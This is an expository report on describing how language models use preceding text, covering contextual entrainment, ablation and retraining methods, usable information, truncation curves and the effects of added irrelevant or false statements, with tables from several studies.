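# How to describe a language model's use of context without assuming human cognition

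## What counts as a description of context use

A language model is a computer program that uses the text so far to compute how likely each possible next word is. Repeating this computation produces a chatbot's answer, so the answer depends on the text that comes before it. Changing a sentence in the prompt may change the answer, or only its probability. Researchers study this dependence by removing, adding, or moving text and tracing the effects through the model's internal calculations.

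Researchers often describe a language model's use of context with words from psychology, such as when they write that the model "remembered" an instruction or that an irrelevant remark "distracted" it. These words may turn out to be right, but each implies a particular kind of process behind the output, and an experiment that compares two probabilities does not test for that process. They can instead describe the result precisely enough for others to check it, and leave open whether anything in the model resembles human thought.

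### From tokens to probabilities

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. *Context Collapse* (2026) gives the example of "un", "der" and "stand" as three tokens. The context is all the tokens before the one the model is predicting, including any the model has generated. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take in at once.

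The context is a sequence of tokens x_0, x_1, …, x_{n−1}. The model's output is the next-token distribution p(x_n | x_0 … x_{n−1}), which gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1. To generate text, software picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the context and runs the model again. The probability of a longer passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given all the tokens before it.

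The probabilities come from scores called logits, one for each token, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. Take an invented vocabulary of three tokens, and suppose that some added text raises the logit of "Asia" by 1 and leaves the other two alone:

| Token | Logit before | Probability | Log-probability | Logit after | Probability | Log-probability |
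|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 3 | 0.844 | −0.17 | 3 | 0.705 | −0.35 |
| Asia | 1 | 0.114 | −2.17 | 2 | 0.259 | −1.35 |
| Africa | 0 | 0.042 | −3.17 | 0 | 0.035 | −3.35 |

The log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability. It is zero when the probability is 1 and becomes more negative as the probability shrinks. The target is the token or passage the researcher chooses to measure, and the loss is the target's negative log-probability, averaged when there are several targets. With "Europe" as the target, the loss rises from 0.17 to 0.35 even though the logit of "Europe" doesn't change. Softmax makes the probabilities sum to 1, so when the probability of "Asia" rises, the combined probability of the other tokens must fall. For the same reason, adding 1 to every logit would change no probability.

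Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the transformer the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token position and updates the lists layer by layer. At each position, components called attention heads each compute a weight for that position and every earlier one, copy information from them in proportion to the weights, and add the result to the current list. The other main component, the feedforward layer, processes one token at a time, according to lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2025). So an early sentence can affect the computation at the end of the prompt only through attention. At that point, the model computes the logits from the last list of numbers.

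### Four claims about one prompt

Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, gave Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model with about eight billion parameters, the unfinished sentence "Greece is located on the continent of". With nothing before it, the model put most weight on the correct answer. They then placed "Japan is in Asia" in front, and the probability of "Asia" rose, although the added sentence has no bearing on where Greece is. The single token "Asia" in front was enough to produce a rise. Someone who has watched this happen could go on to make any of four claims:

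1. The probability of "Asia" rises when "Japan is in Asia" comes first. This is a description of outputs.
2. Certain components of the model carry the rise. This is a description of internals.
3. There is an account of the rise from which one can predict, before running the model, when it will occur. This is an explanation.
4. The sentence distracts or primes the model as it would a person. This is a cognitive-process claim.

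To describe context use by its effect on outputs, we run the model with and without the context and take the difference in a token's log probability. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, write this as log π(w | c, q) − log π(w | q), where π is the model's distribution, q is the query, c is the text placed in front of it, and w is the token of interest. When w occurs in c and the difference is positive, this is an instance of what Niu and colleagues named contextual entrainment, in which a token's logit or probability goes up because the token appeared earlier in the context.

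Such a description doesn't establish that the model's answer has changed. On similar prompts, which ask what continent a landmark is on, Niu and colleagues found that adding a sentence naming a wrong continent raised that continent's average probability from 0.0088 to 0.07. The right continent's average probability fell from 0.36 to 0.28, with its logit almost unchanged, much as in the invented table. The right continent was still much more probable on average, so "the probability of 'Asia' rises" can be true when "the model now answers 'Asia'" is false.

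A researcher has to intervene on a model to describe its internals. Niu and colleagues searched for attention heads that shrink the effect when their outputs are set to zero, and found 52 of the model's 1,024 for the landmark prompts. Switching those heads off raised the correct continent's lead over the distracting one from 2.51 to 9.14 logits. That result alone doesn't show whether switching off any 52 heads would do as much. Liu and Chu ran that kind of control in their work on whole sentences, and switching off random sets of heads of matching size barely changed the effect. Knowing which heads matter still doesn't explain what they compute or why training produced them.

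The cognitive-process claim needs different evidence, about the process in people and in the model. Priming, in psychology, is the influence of a recent exposure on a person's later response. People who had just read about Japan might well say "Asia" a little more often, but that would only show a similarity between their outputs and the model's. Niu and colleagues do not make the cognitive-process claim. They write that "entrainment" implies no connection with brain entrainment, in which neural rhythms follow the rhythm of speech, or with lexical entrainment, in which partners in a conversation settle on the same words.

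"Distraction" is harder to separate from its human connotations, since these researchers use it freely too. Liu and Chu at least define it numerically, as the change in average log-probability that added text causes in any response other than the added text itself. The change can be positive for a correct response, so a model can be "distracted" towards the right answer. Nobody would talk that way about a person, which suggests the word is purely technical here.

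### Description and explanation

Nguyen (2024) distinguishes describing from explaining in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*. Nguyen approximated a transformer's predictions with simple rules based on counts of short token sequences in its training data. For each context, Nguyen took the model's prediction and then picked the closest rule from a list. Nguyen calls this "post-hoc, per-instance approximation" descriptive. An explanation would give reasons that let one predict when a particular rule will fit and why.

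The best rule's top prediction matched the model's 78% of the time on a set of children's stories, so the model's predictions clearly have structure. But picking the best rule requires already having the model's prediction, so the rule can't be used to forecast it.

The Greece prompt has the same problem on a small scale. The rise in "Asia" fits the rule "repeat a word from the added sentence", but it fits "answer in the pattern of the last statement" equally well, since "Greece is in Asia" follows the pattern of "Japan is in Asia". To go further, we have to state what each rule predicts for cases nobody has run yet. For example, we could ask whether "Japan" also rises, or what happens when the added text is one random word, such as "Promotion", with no pattern to follow. Niu and colleagues found that random words rose too, which favours repetition. They also found that false statements have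 a stronger effect than true ones, which repetition alone gives no reason to expect.

Some results fall between Nguyen's two categories. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured how much added text raises the logit of a word it contains, in models of different sizes. Within one model family, from 111 million to 13 billion parameters, the rise followed a power law, E(N) = a·N^b, where N is the number of parameters. The exponent b was −0.33 when the added text was a false statement about the question and +0.22 when it was a random word. Doubling the number of parameters therefore cuts the effect of the false statement by about a fifth and increases the effect of the random word by about a sixth. The exponents had the same signs in a second family.

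With that formula, one can estimate the effect for an untested model size in the same family, so it does more than fit individual cases after the fact. But it doesn't explain why the effect occurs. Kukreja and colleagues suggest that copying and the filtering of inappropriate content both strengthen with size and have opposing effects, but they measured only behaviour and did not trace a mechanism.

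It still seems best to call such a regularity a description. In this broader sense, a description is any stated and testable regularity that links features of the context to a model's outputs or internal states, whether someone fitted it afterwards or uses it to predict. A tide table, for example, forecasts high water quite well without mentioning the moon. Contextual entrainment is also predictive in its general form (any token that has appeared gets a higher logit). On Nguyen's narrower usage, it would either have no name or count as an explanation merely because it is accurate. An explanation adds the reason for a regularity, and with it some idea of where the regularity will stop. We can't tell from the power law alone, for instance, whether it holds at a hundred billion parameters.

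### Context and co-text

"Context" also has an older, wider meaning that is easy to confuse with the narrower one. Durt (2025), in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding and Large Language Models*, separates the two by using the linguistic term "co-text" for the surrounding text. Context is then the relevant co-text plus the relevant features of the situation: who is speaking, to whom, for what purpose, and what they share. *Conversational Alignment with Artificial Intelligence in Context* (2025) uses "context" in this wider sense, for the situated interactions with other people that shape human conversation.

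Suppose a teacher points at a map of Asia and then asks a pupil what continent Greece is on. In Durt's terms, the map is part of the context but not of the co-text, which is the surrounding text. A language model can't use the map unless someone converts it into tokens, so machine-learning researchers use "context" to mean Durt's co-text. Because their usage is well established, this report follows it and uses "the wider situation" for the rest of what Durt calls context.

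A model with fixed weights computes the same distribution from the same tokens, apart from small numerical differences, regardless of who typed them or why. Experiments that change the tokens can therefore measure only dependence on co-text. However, Pütz (2025), in *Co-textual dopes*, points out that human and machine produce the co-text of a chat together, and that the user can guide the system towards the relevant context through cues in that text. For example, a pupil who types "this is for my geography exam" adds part of the situation to the co-text, and researchers can then measure its effect as they would that of any other sentence.

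Durt concludes that language models do not understand language from two premises: models process only co-text, and understanding a text requires relating it to context beyond the co-text. The distinction between co-text and context helps to state the first premise but doesn't support the second, which some people reject. Durt quotes the computer scientist Christopher Manning, who holds that understanding meaning consists of understanding networks of connections between linguistic forms, and who concludes that language models learn meanings. In Manning's example, someone who knows only that a shehnai is like a traditional Indian oboe already has some of the word's meaning.

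Durt answers that this person already understands "oboe" and "Indian", and that someone who had only the relations among unknown symbols would learn no meaning from them. Durt may be right, but Manning could fully accept the distinction between co-text and context and still disagree, because they differ about what understanding requires. Both could also give the same report of the Greece experiment, that one probability rose when one sentence was added.

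Durt prefers to ask how far computations on co-text can make up for the missing context. That question is at least partly empirical, and an answer would have to start with measurements of co-text.

### Choices to fix before measuring

"The probability of 'Asia' rises" is still an incomplete description. It leaves out the model, the target, the unit of context, the basis for comparison, and the measure. Each of these can change the result.

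A description of context use has to specify the model's version. When Liu and Chu put a true but unhelpful statement before factual questions, accuracy fell from 57.0% to 7.6% in the base version of Google's Gemma-2-9B, but only from 80.8% to 74.3% in the version trained further to follow instructions. The description also has to specify settings, such as whether the model writes out its reasoning before answering, because that reasoning becomes part of the context for everything after it. Liu and Chu turned this mode off for one model family to keep the reasoning out of the text they scored. All three sets of experiments on entrainment used open-weight models of at most 72 billion parameters, so their results may not carry over to the large commercial systems of 2026.

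The target may be a token or a passage. For the capital of Nigeria, Niu and colleagues had to score "Abu" because the tokeniser splits "Abuja". A sentence's score is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so long sentences tend to score lower. Liu and Chu therefore divide by the number of tokens. The unit of context also matters. If the researcher adds or removes "Japan is in Asia" as a block, the result measures the effect of the whole block, and showing that the word "Asia" was responsible requires a further comparison.

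The comparison condition and the output measure can each change the impression a result gives. For the landmark prompts, Niu and colleagues report that a related sentence lowered the correct answer's logit by 0.13 on average, and an unrelated sentence lowered it by 1.47. The unrelated sentence looks about ten times as harmful by that measure, but the correct answer's probability fell by nearly the same amount in both cases, 0.08 and 0.09, presumably because the unrelated sentence also lowered the logits of competing tokens. The choice of comparison matters too, because the related sentence lowers the probability by 0.08 compared with no added text but makes almost no difference compared with an unrelated sentence.

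These choices may also explain why two studies disagree about model size. Kukreja and colleagues found that the effect of false statements falls steeply as models grow, from 9.69 logits in their smallest model to 2.30 in the largest. Liu and Chu found that it increases slightly with size. Kukreja and colleagues scored single tokens by their logits in two older model families, while Liu and Chu scored whole sentences by average log-probability in four newer ones. Neither study isolates which of these differences reversed the trend.

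## Removing or scrambling parts of the context

Niu and colleagues added a sentence to a short prompt and measured what changed. To find out how much a model gains from existing context, researchers usually run an ablation. They take ordinary text, remove or scramble some of what comes before the target, and measure how much the loss rises. Deleting a paragraph measures what the whole paragraph contributes. Shuffling its words keeps the vocabulary but destroys the order, so comparing the two results gives an idea of how much the order matters.

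### Altering the context of a trained model

In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) removed or scrambled parts of the context given to LSTMs, a type of network common in language modelling before the transformer. An LSTM processes tokens one at a time and carries information forward in a fixed-size list of numbers. It has no attention heads to copy from earlier positions. The researchers trained one LSTM on Wall Street Journal articles and another on Wikipedia, and changed the context only at test time.

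They reported their results in perplexity, which is e to the power of the loss, so a rise of 0.01 in loss raises perplexity by about 1%. Cutting the context to the last 150 tokens for the news text, or the last 250 for the Wikipedia text, raised perplexity by only 1%. They concluded that the LSTM could use about 200 tokens of context on average.

Shuffling the words inside a 20-token window clearly affected the loss only when the window fell within the last 20 tokens before the target. Shuffling everything more than 50 tokens back had no effect. Replacing those distant tokens with a random passage from the training data raised the loss, so the predictions depended on which words were there but not on their order.

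Khandelwal and colleagues also deleted words by type. When they removed the content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) more than five tokens before the target in the news text, perplexity rose by about 65%. Deleting the same number of words at random raised it by 17%. Removing the function words, such as "the" and "of", raised it by about 15%, close to the effect of deleting that many words at random. Without the random control, the 15% would look like evidence that function words matter in particular.

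### Missing information and unusual input

If an LSTM trained on unaltered newspaper text has a higher loss when nouns are removed from the context, the nouns may have carried information, or the remaining text may be so unlike the training data that the model predicts badly from it. Khandelwal and colleagues acknowledged this and called their measured losses upper bounds, which would probably be lower if the model had also been trained on altered text.

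A comparison in Khandelwal and colleagues' discussion suggests how much unfamiliar input can raise perplexity. Chelba and colleagues had trained an LSTM on the same news text with only 13 tokens of context, and its perplexity was about 8% higher than with unlimited context. When Khandelwal and colleagues cut the context of their normally trained LSTM to 13 tokens, perplexity rose by 25%. The two models also differed in how training passed errors back through the network, but if the restricted training explains the whole gap, about two thirds of the 25% rise came from unfamiliar input. Deleting every noun changes the input much more than truncation does.

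### Training a separate model for each ablation

O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, trained a new model for every ablation so that the ablated contexts would be normal input for it. If a model trained on contexts that contain only nouns still has a higher loss than one trained on full contexts, the deleted words must have carried useful information.

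The quantity they measured is based on usable information, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020. O'Connor and Andreas illustrate it with the example of a password. Suppose a text first gives the hash of a user's password, which is a scrambled code computed from it, and later gives the password itself. In principle the hash nearly determines the password, because very few passwords produce it. But no known program can efficiently recover the password from the hash, so seeing the hash doesn't lower any model's loss on the password, and the hash's usable information is zero.

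For a class of models V, a context X and a target Y, the definition is:

I_V(X → Y) = (lowest loss on Y without X) − (lowest loss on Y given X)

Each "lowest loss" is the best that any model in V can achieve. In practice, the researcher trains one model without X and another with it, and subtracts. To measure an ablation, O'Connor and Andreas compare three losses:

ablated information = (L_ablated − L_full) / (L_none − L_full)

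Here L_full is the loss of a model trained with some extra context, L_none is the loss of a model trained without it, and L_ablated is the loss of a model trained with an ablated version of it. In a hypothetical example, the loss is 3.00 without the extra context, 2.90 with all of it, and 2.94 with its words shuffled. The extra context lowers the loss by 0.10, and shuffling reverses 0.04 of that reduction, so shuffling removes 40% of the usable information and leaves 60%.

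O'Connor and Andreas trained all their models from scratch on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 103 million words, using the architecture of GPT-2, an early transformer from OpenAI. Each ablation changed a block of 512 tokens, and up to 512 tokens of intact text followed the block. They call targets in the first 256 intact tokens mid-range and targets in the next 256 long-range, so at least 256 intact tokens separate a long-range target from the ablated block. The table shows how much of the block's usable information each change removed.

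| Change to the 512-token block | Mid-range | Long-range |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all words | 41% | 84% |
| Shuffle three-word groups across the whole block | 31% | 50% |
| Shuffle three-word groups within each sentence | 16% | 35% |
| Shuffle the words inside each three-word group | 14% | 41% |
| Shuffle the order of the sentences | 17% | 14% |
| Substitute earlier text from the same document | 55% | 69% |
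| Keep only named entities and quantities | 39% | 31% |

Word order far from the target clearly matters by this measure, and most of the effect seems to come from local order. Shuffling all the words removed 84% of the long-range information, but reordering intact sentences removed only 14%. The LSTM's insensitivity to word order beyond 50 tokens doesn't carry over to these transformers. The change of method is very unlikely to explain this difference, because retraining should make the effect of shuffling look smaller.

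Some of the milder changes would turn "man bites dog" into "dog bites man", yet at mid-range they removed only about 15% of the information. Another test replaced the context with the preceding 512 tokens of the same article, to see whether distant context merely indicates the topic. The substitute is usually on much the same topic, but it still lost more than half of the information in both ranges.

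The figures to use from O'Connor and Andreas are those in their results section, because their abstract understates the losses. They write in the abstract that shuffling words within sentences and deleting everything except nouns each remove "less than 15%" of the usable information, at both mid-range and long range. In the results section, shuffling all the words within each sentence removed 55% at long range, and keeping only nouns removed 20% at mid-range. None of the seven changes in the table stays below 15% in both columns.

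The percentages are also shares of a small gain. Extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by roughly 4%, or about 0.04 in loss. Removing 84% of a gain that size would raise the loss by only about 0.03.

At long range, models trained with only the content words of the distant block predicted better than models trained with the whole block. By the definition this shouldn't happen, because a model that receives every word could learn to ignore the function words. O'Connor and Andreas suspect overfitting. Their model's perplexity was about 11% worse on new text than on its training text, and deleting words may have left it less to overfit. The result shows a weakness in the method, which is that the definition uses the lowest loss in the class but an experiment measures only the loss that one training run reached. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) makes the same point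 about large models, since nobody can guarantee that training has found the best model in the class.

### One trained model or a class of models

O'Connor and Andreas also repeated several of the experiments the older way, applying the ablations only at test time to a model trained on unaltered text. Reordering words or groups of words within sentences again did fairly little harm at mid-range. But deleting words by type raised the loss a good deal, even for deletions that had removed no usable information in the experiments with retraining.

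These results are compatible. The test-time result describes how much one trained model's loss rises on a given input, while the retrained result describes what a class of models can learn with this architecture, amount of data and training procedure. Someone who wants to know how a particular chatbot will cope with notes that leave out the verbs needs the test-time result, but the retrained result is more useful for deciding whether to store long documents as lists of nouns and train a model on those.

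A retrained model can't show which features the original model depended on. Suppose a name appears in both an article's heading and its first sentence. A model trained without headings could get the name from the sentence, so deleting headings would remove almost no usable information, even if the original model always copied the name from the heading.

Training with different contexts also changes what a model stores in its weights. In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on exam questions in health, economics, law and psychology. They paired every training question with eight documents and varied how many came from the question's subject. Models trained with eight relevant documents scored higher than models trained with irrelevant ones when the test context included documents that supported the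 right answer, but lower when it included no documents. Uzunoglu and colleagues argue that storing information in the weights is less necessary if the training context already supplies it.

If they are right, a model trained without the extra context may partly compensate with stored knowledge. L_none would then be lower than the loss of an ordinary model whose context is cut after training, so the two methods would give different estimates of the context's value even with no words shuffled.

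### Substitutes for retraining

O'Connor and Andreas needed roughly 100 training runs for their paper. Few researchers could afford that many with a 70-billion-parameter model, and the studies of current models below all ablate the context at test time. These studies have to either make the altered input as ordinary as possible or estimate how much of the drop in performance comes from the input being unusual.

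Replacing a passage with blanks can itself lower a model's performance. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), models from the Llama and Mistral families could attend only to the relevant evidence and the question, yet their performance still dropped by at least 7.9% when the input included 30,000 masked tokens. This may be partly because the blanks push the evidence further from the question.

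Natural text is often a better filler. Khandelwal and colleagues used random passages from the training data, which look normal word by word but change the subject abruptly at each end. A passage from earlier in the same document fits more smoothly. A random passage removes both the topic and the details of the original, while one from the same document removes mainly the details, so experiments with the two fillers measure different things. Any filler also makes its own words more probable through contextual entrainment. Averaging results over several fillers is safer than relying on one.

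Researchers can also shuffle chunks of a context instead of individual words. In *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026) cut long contexts into chunks of 24, 240 or 2,400 tokens and shuffled them, leaving the chunk next to the target in place. The models benefited less from the shuffled contexts than from the intact ones, and the difference was larger for smaller chunks. Lufkin and colleagues chose not to shuffle every word because a model trained on ordinary text would then be predicting the target from a kind of text it wasn't trained on, and the estimate of the context's contribution could even be negative.

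When a model chooses between a few answers, researchers can estimate part of the input-shift effect directly. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) gave eight language models pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. They then deleted all the nouns. On MNLI, a well-known set of such pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave its most common answer 52% of the time with intact sentences and 87% without nouns. Its margin above chance accuracy fell to 22% of its original size.

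To correct for this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis subtracted each answer's average score over all the items before picking the highest score, which cancels any constant preference for one answer. After the correction the model kept 49%. So a good part of the apparent loss was a drift towards one answer, and the model's scores still distinguished many of the items. They also tried a simple substitute for retraining, putting five examples without nouns in the prompt, but it didn't help.

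The choice of what to delete can also mislead. A long prompt usually mixes relevant and irrelevant text, and indiscriminate cutting removes both. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026), which covers eight combinations of benchmark and model, reports that indiscriminate cuts did significant harm, but that the harm disappeared when the cuts took relevance into account and kept the same nominal share of the prompt. The same happened with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A drop in score after indiscriminate cutting therefore can't show that the model needs long prompts, because the cut may have removed the answer.

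### How far back current models use context

Truncation is the mildest ablation because it leaves the remaining text intact, and researchers have taken it further than other ablations with current models. Lufkin and colleagues tested four open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, two from the Qwen3.5 family and two from Llama 3.1. They took 500 books and 500 long scientific documents, chose 32-token targets at several points in each, and measured the loss on those targets with increasing amounts of the preceding text, in documents of up to about 131,000 tokens.

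The loss fell with every doubling of the context and showed no sign of levelling off. The gain from each doubling shrank roughly as a power law, with exponents between 0.27 and 0.38, so each gain was about a fifth smaller than the one before. But for computer code, the gain per doubling stayed constant up to about a kilobyte of context before it began to shrink.

Khandelwal and colleagues' figure of 200 tokens was evidently not a general limit on how neural networks use context. But the newer curve could describe either how these four models use text or how much the earlier parts of a book reveal about the later parts. Lufkin and colleagues interpret it the second way and treat the models as measuring instruments.

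### Whether a loss curve describes the model or the text

Changing either the model or the text while keeping the other fixed separates their effects. Any difference between models' curves on the same text is due to the models. If one model gives different curves on different texts, the texts contribute to the difference, although the model may have had more training on one kind of text than another.

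The two older studies allow a comparison of the first sort. Khandelwal et al. and O'Connor and Andreas evaluated their models on the same Wikipedia articles, which total 217,646 words. Context beyond 250 tokens improved the LSTM's perplexity by about 1%, while the transformer's improved by roughly 4% between 256 and 768 tokens. The studies differed in training data and vocabulary as well as architecture, but the articles can hardly explain the gap, so the 200-token figure mostly reflected the LSTM.

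Lufkin and colleagues found that the larger models had lower losses throughout, but the curves had nearly the same shape in all four models. The shape is therefore more likely than the level, which depends on the model, to reflect a property of the text.

Barenholtz (2026), in *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, goes further in using models to study text. Using Llama-3.1-8B as the main model, Barenholtz measured the perplexity of 30-token targets in fiction, news, talks and conversation, in seven languages. The context before each target grew in steps from nothing to 1,024 tokens. At every step, Barenholtz also measured the perplexity with the same context tokens in random order. The contextual persistence at distance d is the improvement per token from extending the intact context past d, minus the improvement per token from extending the scrambled context past d.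 It is meant to isolate the contribution of word order.

Contextual persistence fell approximately as 1/d. The exponent averaged 1.04 over ten collections of text, and 1.18 when Barenholtz used log-probability instead of perplexity. With an exponent of 1, a token 500 places back contributes a tenth as much as a token 50 places back. But there are ten times as many tokens between 100 and 1,000 places back as between 10 and 100, so the two ranges contribute about equally in total.

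Barenholtz then ran the same procedure on random tokens, which have no order. The plain perplexity curve still fell with longer context and looked like a power law, with a slope of about −1.27 for Llama and −1.34 for a second probe, Mistral-7B. So a falling curve of this kind doesn't prove that the text has long-range structure. With random tokens, the fall comes only from the model, whose predictions presumably adapt to the random input as more of it arrives. After Barenholtz subtracted the scrambled baseline, almost nothing remained for the random tokens, but a clear 1/d pattern remained for human language.

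This is good evidence that the pattern depends on something in the text, but the input-shift problem affects the baseline, because neither probe had trained on scrambled prose. O'Connor and Andreas found that models trained on shuffled context still got 59% of its usable information at mid-range, and a model that meets scrambled prose only at test time may get much less. Some of the effect that Barenholtz attributes to word order could therefore be caused by the unfamiliar input. The control with random tokens wouldn't reveal this, because shuffling random tokens gives more random tokens. Retraining a small model on scrambled text, or at least fine-tuning one, would show how much of the 1/d pattern remains.

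Barenholtz says "persistence" is a statistical term and doesn't refer to a cognitive process. The study measures finished text, which doesn't show whether a writer's memory fades in the same way. Barenholtz proposes to study that question separately, using reading times and brain responses.

Both of Barenholtz's probes are transformers, so their agreement could come from a shared limitation. One way around this is to measure the text without a language model. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, counted how often pairs of characters occur at a given separation in a large collection of web pages. They found small but real correlations between characters thousands of places apart. The losses of four language models on the same collection also kept falling as the context grew to about 10,000 characters. The correlations alone don't prove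 that distant characters depend on each other directly, because a chain of short-range dependencies can also produce them, but they do show that the long-range structure isn't an artifact of the models.

Scheibner and colleagues also followed one model through its training. Its loss with short contexts soon came close to its final value, while its loss with long contexts improved much more slowly. The text stayed the same, so the change in the curve was entirely due to changes in the model. Differences between genres were harder to interpret. Poems reached a plateau that web pages and Wikipedia didn't, and Scheibner and colleagues say it is unclear whether this is due to poetry itself or to how much of it the models had trained on.

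When nouns were deleted in Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's experiments, the systems that answered directly kept 36% to 72% of their above-chance performance on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, a set whose creators had asked people to write items that would fool strong models. The researchers then built 368 new items that no model could have trained on, some in MNLI's style and some without the cues that give away its answers, such as "not" in the sentences that contradict. All eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items. When the researchers instead deleted function words, which carry many of those cues, the advantage reversed. The high scores without nouns therefore came largely from how people had written the test.

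## Adding text and measuring what changes

An ablation removes text that belongs with the target. Researchers can also add text, by asking a model the same question with and without an inserted passage. Because each question is compared with itself, differences in difficulty between questions cancel out. Researchers can measure the change in logits, probabilities or the final answer.

The researcher also chooses the passage, so they have some idea beforehand of how it should affect the output. Irrelevant text should not change the output, and neither should text that is on topic but carries no information about the answer. There is no such default for a passage that contradicts what the model has learned, because a user may want the model to follow the passage or to disregard it.

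### Irrelevant text

The Greece prompt is one of many thousands that Niu and colleagues built from LRE, a dataset of more than 10,000 facts in 47 relations, such as the capital of a country or the colour of a fruit. They kept 15 relations and left out some that were too obscure for the models, such as the archenemies of superheroes. In front of each question they placed one of four kinds of text:

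- A related context is a true statement of the same type about something else. Before a question about the colour of mangoes on the inside, it might say that bananas are white on the inside.
- An irrelevant context is a true statement from a relation with no overlap, such as the capital of Canada.
- A random context is a single word drawn from a collection of English texts.
- A counterfactual context is a related statement with a false ending, such as bananas being green on the inside.

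In each pair of runs, they tracked the correct token ("orange") and the distracting token, the one in the added text ("white", "Ottawa" or the random word). They did this for GPT-2 XL and four Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The table gives the averages for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Added text | Change in distracting token's logit | Its probability | Correct token's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
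| Related | +4.08 | 0.005 → 0.03 | 0.39 → 0.47 |
| Irrelevant | +4.92 | 0.00008 → 0.0025 | 0.38 → 0.35 |
| Random word | +4.01 | 0.0003 → 0.0035 | 0.38 → 0.34 |

The distracting token's probability rose in all five models with all three kinds of text. Niu and colleagues describe the increases as 10-fold to 100-fold, from starting values between 0.00001 and 0.001, which fits the irrelevant and random contexts. Related contexts multiplied the probability by only about four to seven, but from a higher starting point, so they produced the largest absolute rise. Even with related contexts, the final probability averaged 0.05 or less.

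The average also combines relations with very different increases. In Llama-3.1-8B, a related statement raised the distracting token's logit by 5.73 for questions about which tool does a job, but by 0.58 for questions about the outside colour of fruit. A colour that suits one fruit is already a likely answer for another, so its logit may have less room to rise.

Models also complete repeated sequences, so that after "A B", a second "A" makes "B" more likely. Contextual entrainment is different because "Promotion" becomes more probable after a question about mangoes even though no earlier word is repeated. Niu and colleagues argue that no linguistic or factual reason could plausibly explain a rise for random words. But documents tend to reuse their own words, so making any word already present more probable might well lower the loss in training.

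Related statements raised the correct token's probability on average in all five models, so "distracting context" is a poor name for them. Niu and colleagues suggest that such statements clarify ambiguous questions. Given the prompt "In Argentina, people speak the language of", Llama-3.1-8B assigned higher probabilities to "love" and "football" than to "Spanish", but "Spanish" ranked above both when the prompt followed a statement that Russians speak Russian.

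Their figures complicate this explanation. For questions about languages, related statements raised the correct token's probability from 0.23 to 0.56, and so did irrelevant ones, while a random word lowered it slightly. Any factual sentence may therefore have been enough to show that a factual ending should follow. For currencies, related statements raised the probability from 0.19 to 0.51 and irrelevant ones made almost no difference, so the topic or wording of the added sentence must have mattered.

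Niu and colleagues found a stronger effect for false statements than for true ones. In their example, which asks about Greece, adding "Japan is in Africa" raises the model's score for "Africa" more than adding "Japan is in Asia" raises its score for "Asia". Because the question isn't about Japan, the larger increase doesn't show that the model accepted the false statement.

The difference may not hold for every model. In the models that Kukreja and colleagues tested, the effect of true, related statements fell with model size, from 7.06 logits to 3.90, but the effect of false statements fell more steeply. In the largest model, the true statements had a larger effect than the false ones. The effect of irrelevant statements grew with size, from 3.02 logits to 4.61, as did that of random words.

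### From single words to whole sentences

A chatbot writes sentences, so a rise in one token's probability at one position is weak evidence that it will repeat a statement. Liu and Chu therefore scored the whole added sentence as a possible reply. They put "Paris is part of France" before a question asking which country Tokyo is in, and measured how much this raised the probability of the Paris sentence as the answer. They tested 26 models from seven families.

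In six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the average log-probability per token rose by 2.02. A rise of that size multiplies a token's probability by about 7.5, so a six-token sentence becomes nearly 200,000 times as probable. The sentence may still be an unlikely reply, since most sentences start with a tiny probability.

Liu and Chu also used the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire about social and political attitudes. They placed an opinion on one issue before a question on another, for example a remark about immigrant neighbours before a question about the importance of family. In the Qwen3 family, this raised the opinion's own log-probability by 3.91 per token in the 0.6-billion-parameter model and by 3.35 in the 32-billion-parameter model. True factual statements also had a smaller effect in larger models, but false ones did not.

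But an opinion on one issue also raised the probability of opinions that the prompt did not contain, and this effect grew with model size in every family. For opinions unrelated to the question, it rose from roughly 0.4–0.6 per token in the smallest models to 0.8–1.0 in the largest. Liu and Chu infer that larger models rely less on repeating tokens and more on the topic and style of the context. These results fit that account, but they don't separate topic from style. Separating them would require adding passages in the same first-person style on subjects that have nothing to do with opinions.

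The added opinions changed some answers too. When a model's reply opposed a survey statement, the model still opposed it 64% of the time after an opposing opinion on another issue was added, and 55% of the time after a supporting one. The nine-point gap suggests that the direction of the added opinion had an effect. Much of the remaining change probably had another cause, because opposing replies stayed on the same side only 79% of the time even when the added text was the model's own earlier reply. Liu and Chu assigned the sides automatically, by comparing each reply with a supporting and an opposing statement, so some apparent changes may be classification errors.

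### Stable accuracy can hide changed answers

Suppose a model answers ten questions, first alone and then after an irrelevant passage:

| Question | Without the passage | With the passage | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | right | right | 0 |
| 8 | right | wrong | −1 |
| 9 | wrong | right | +1 |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | 0 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 0 |

Accuracy is 80% with and without the passage, but adding the passage changed two answers in ten, including the answer to question 8.

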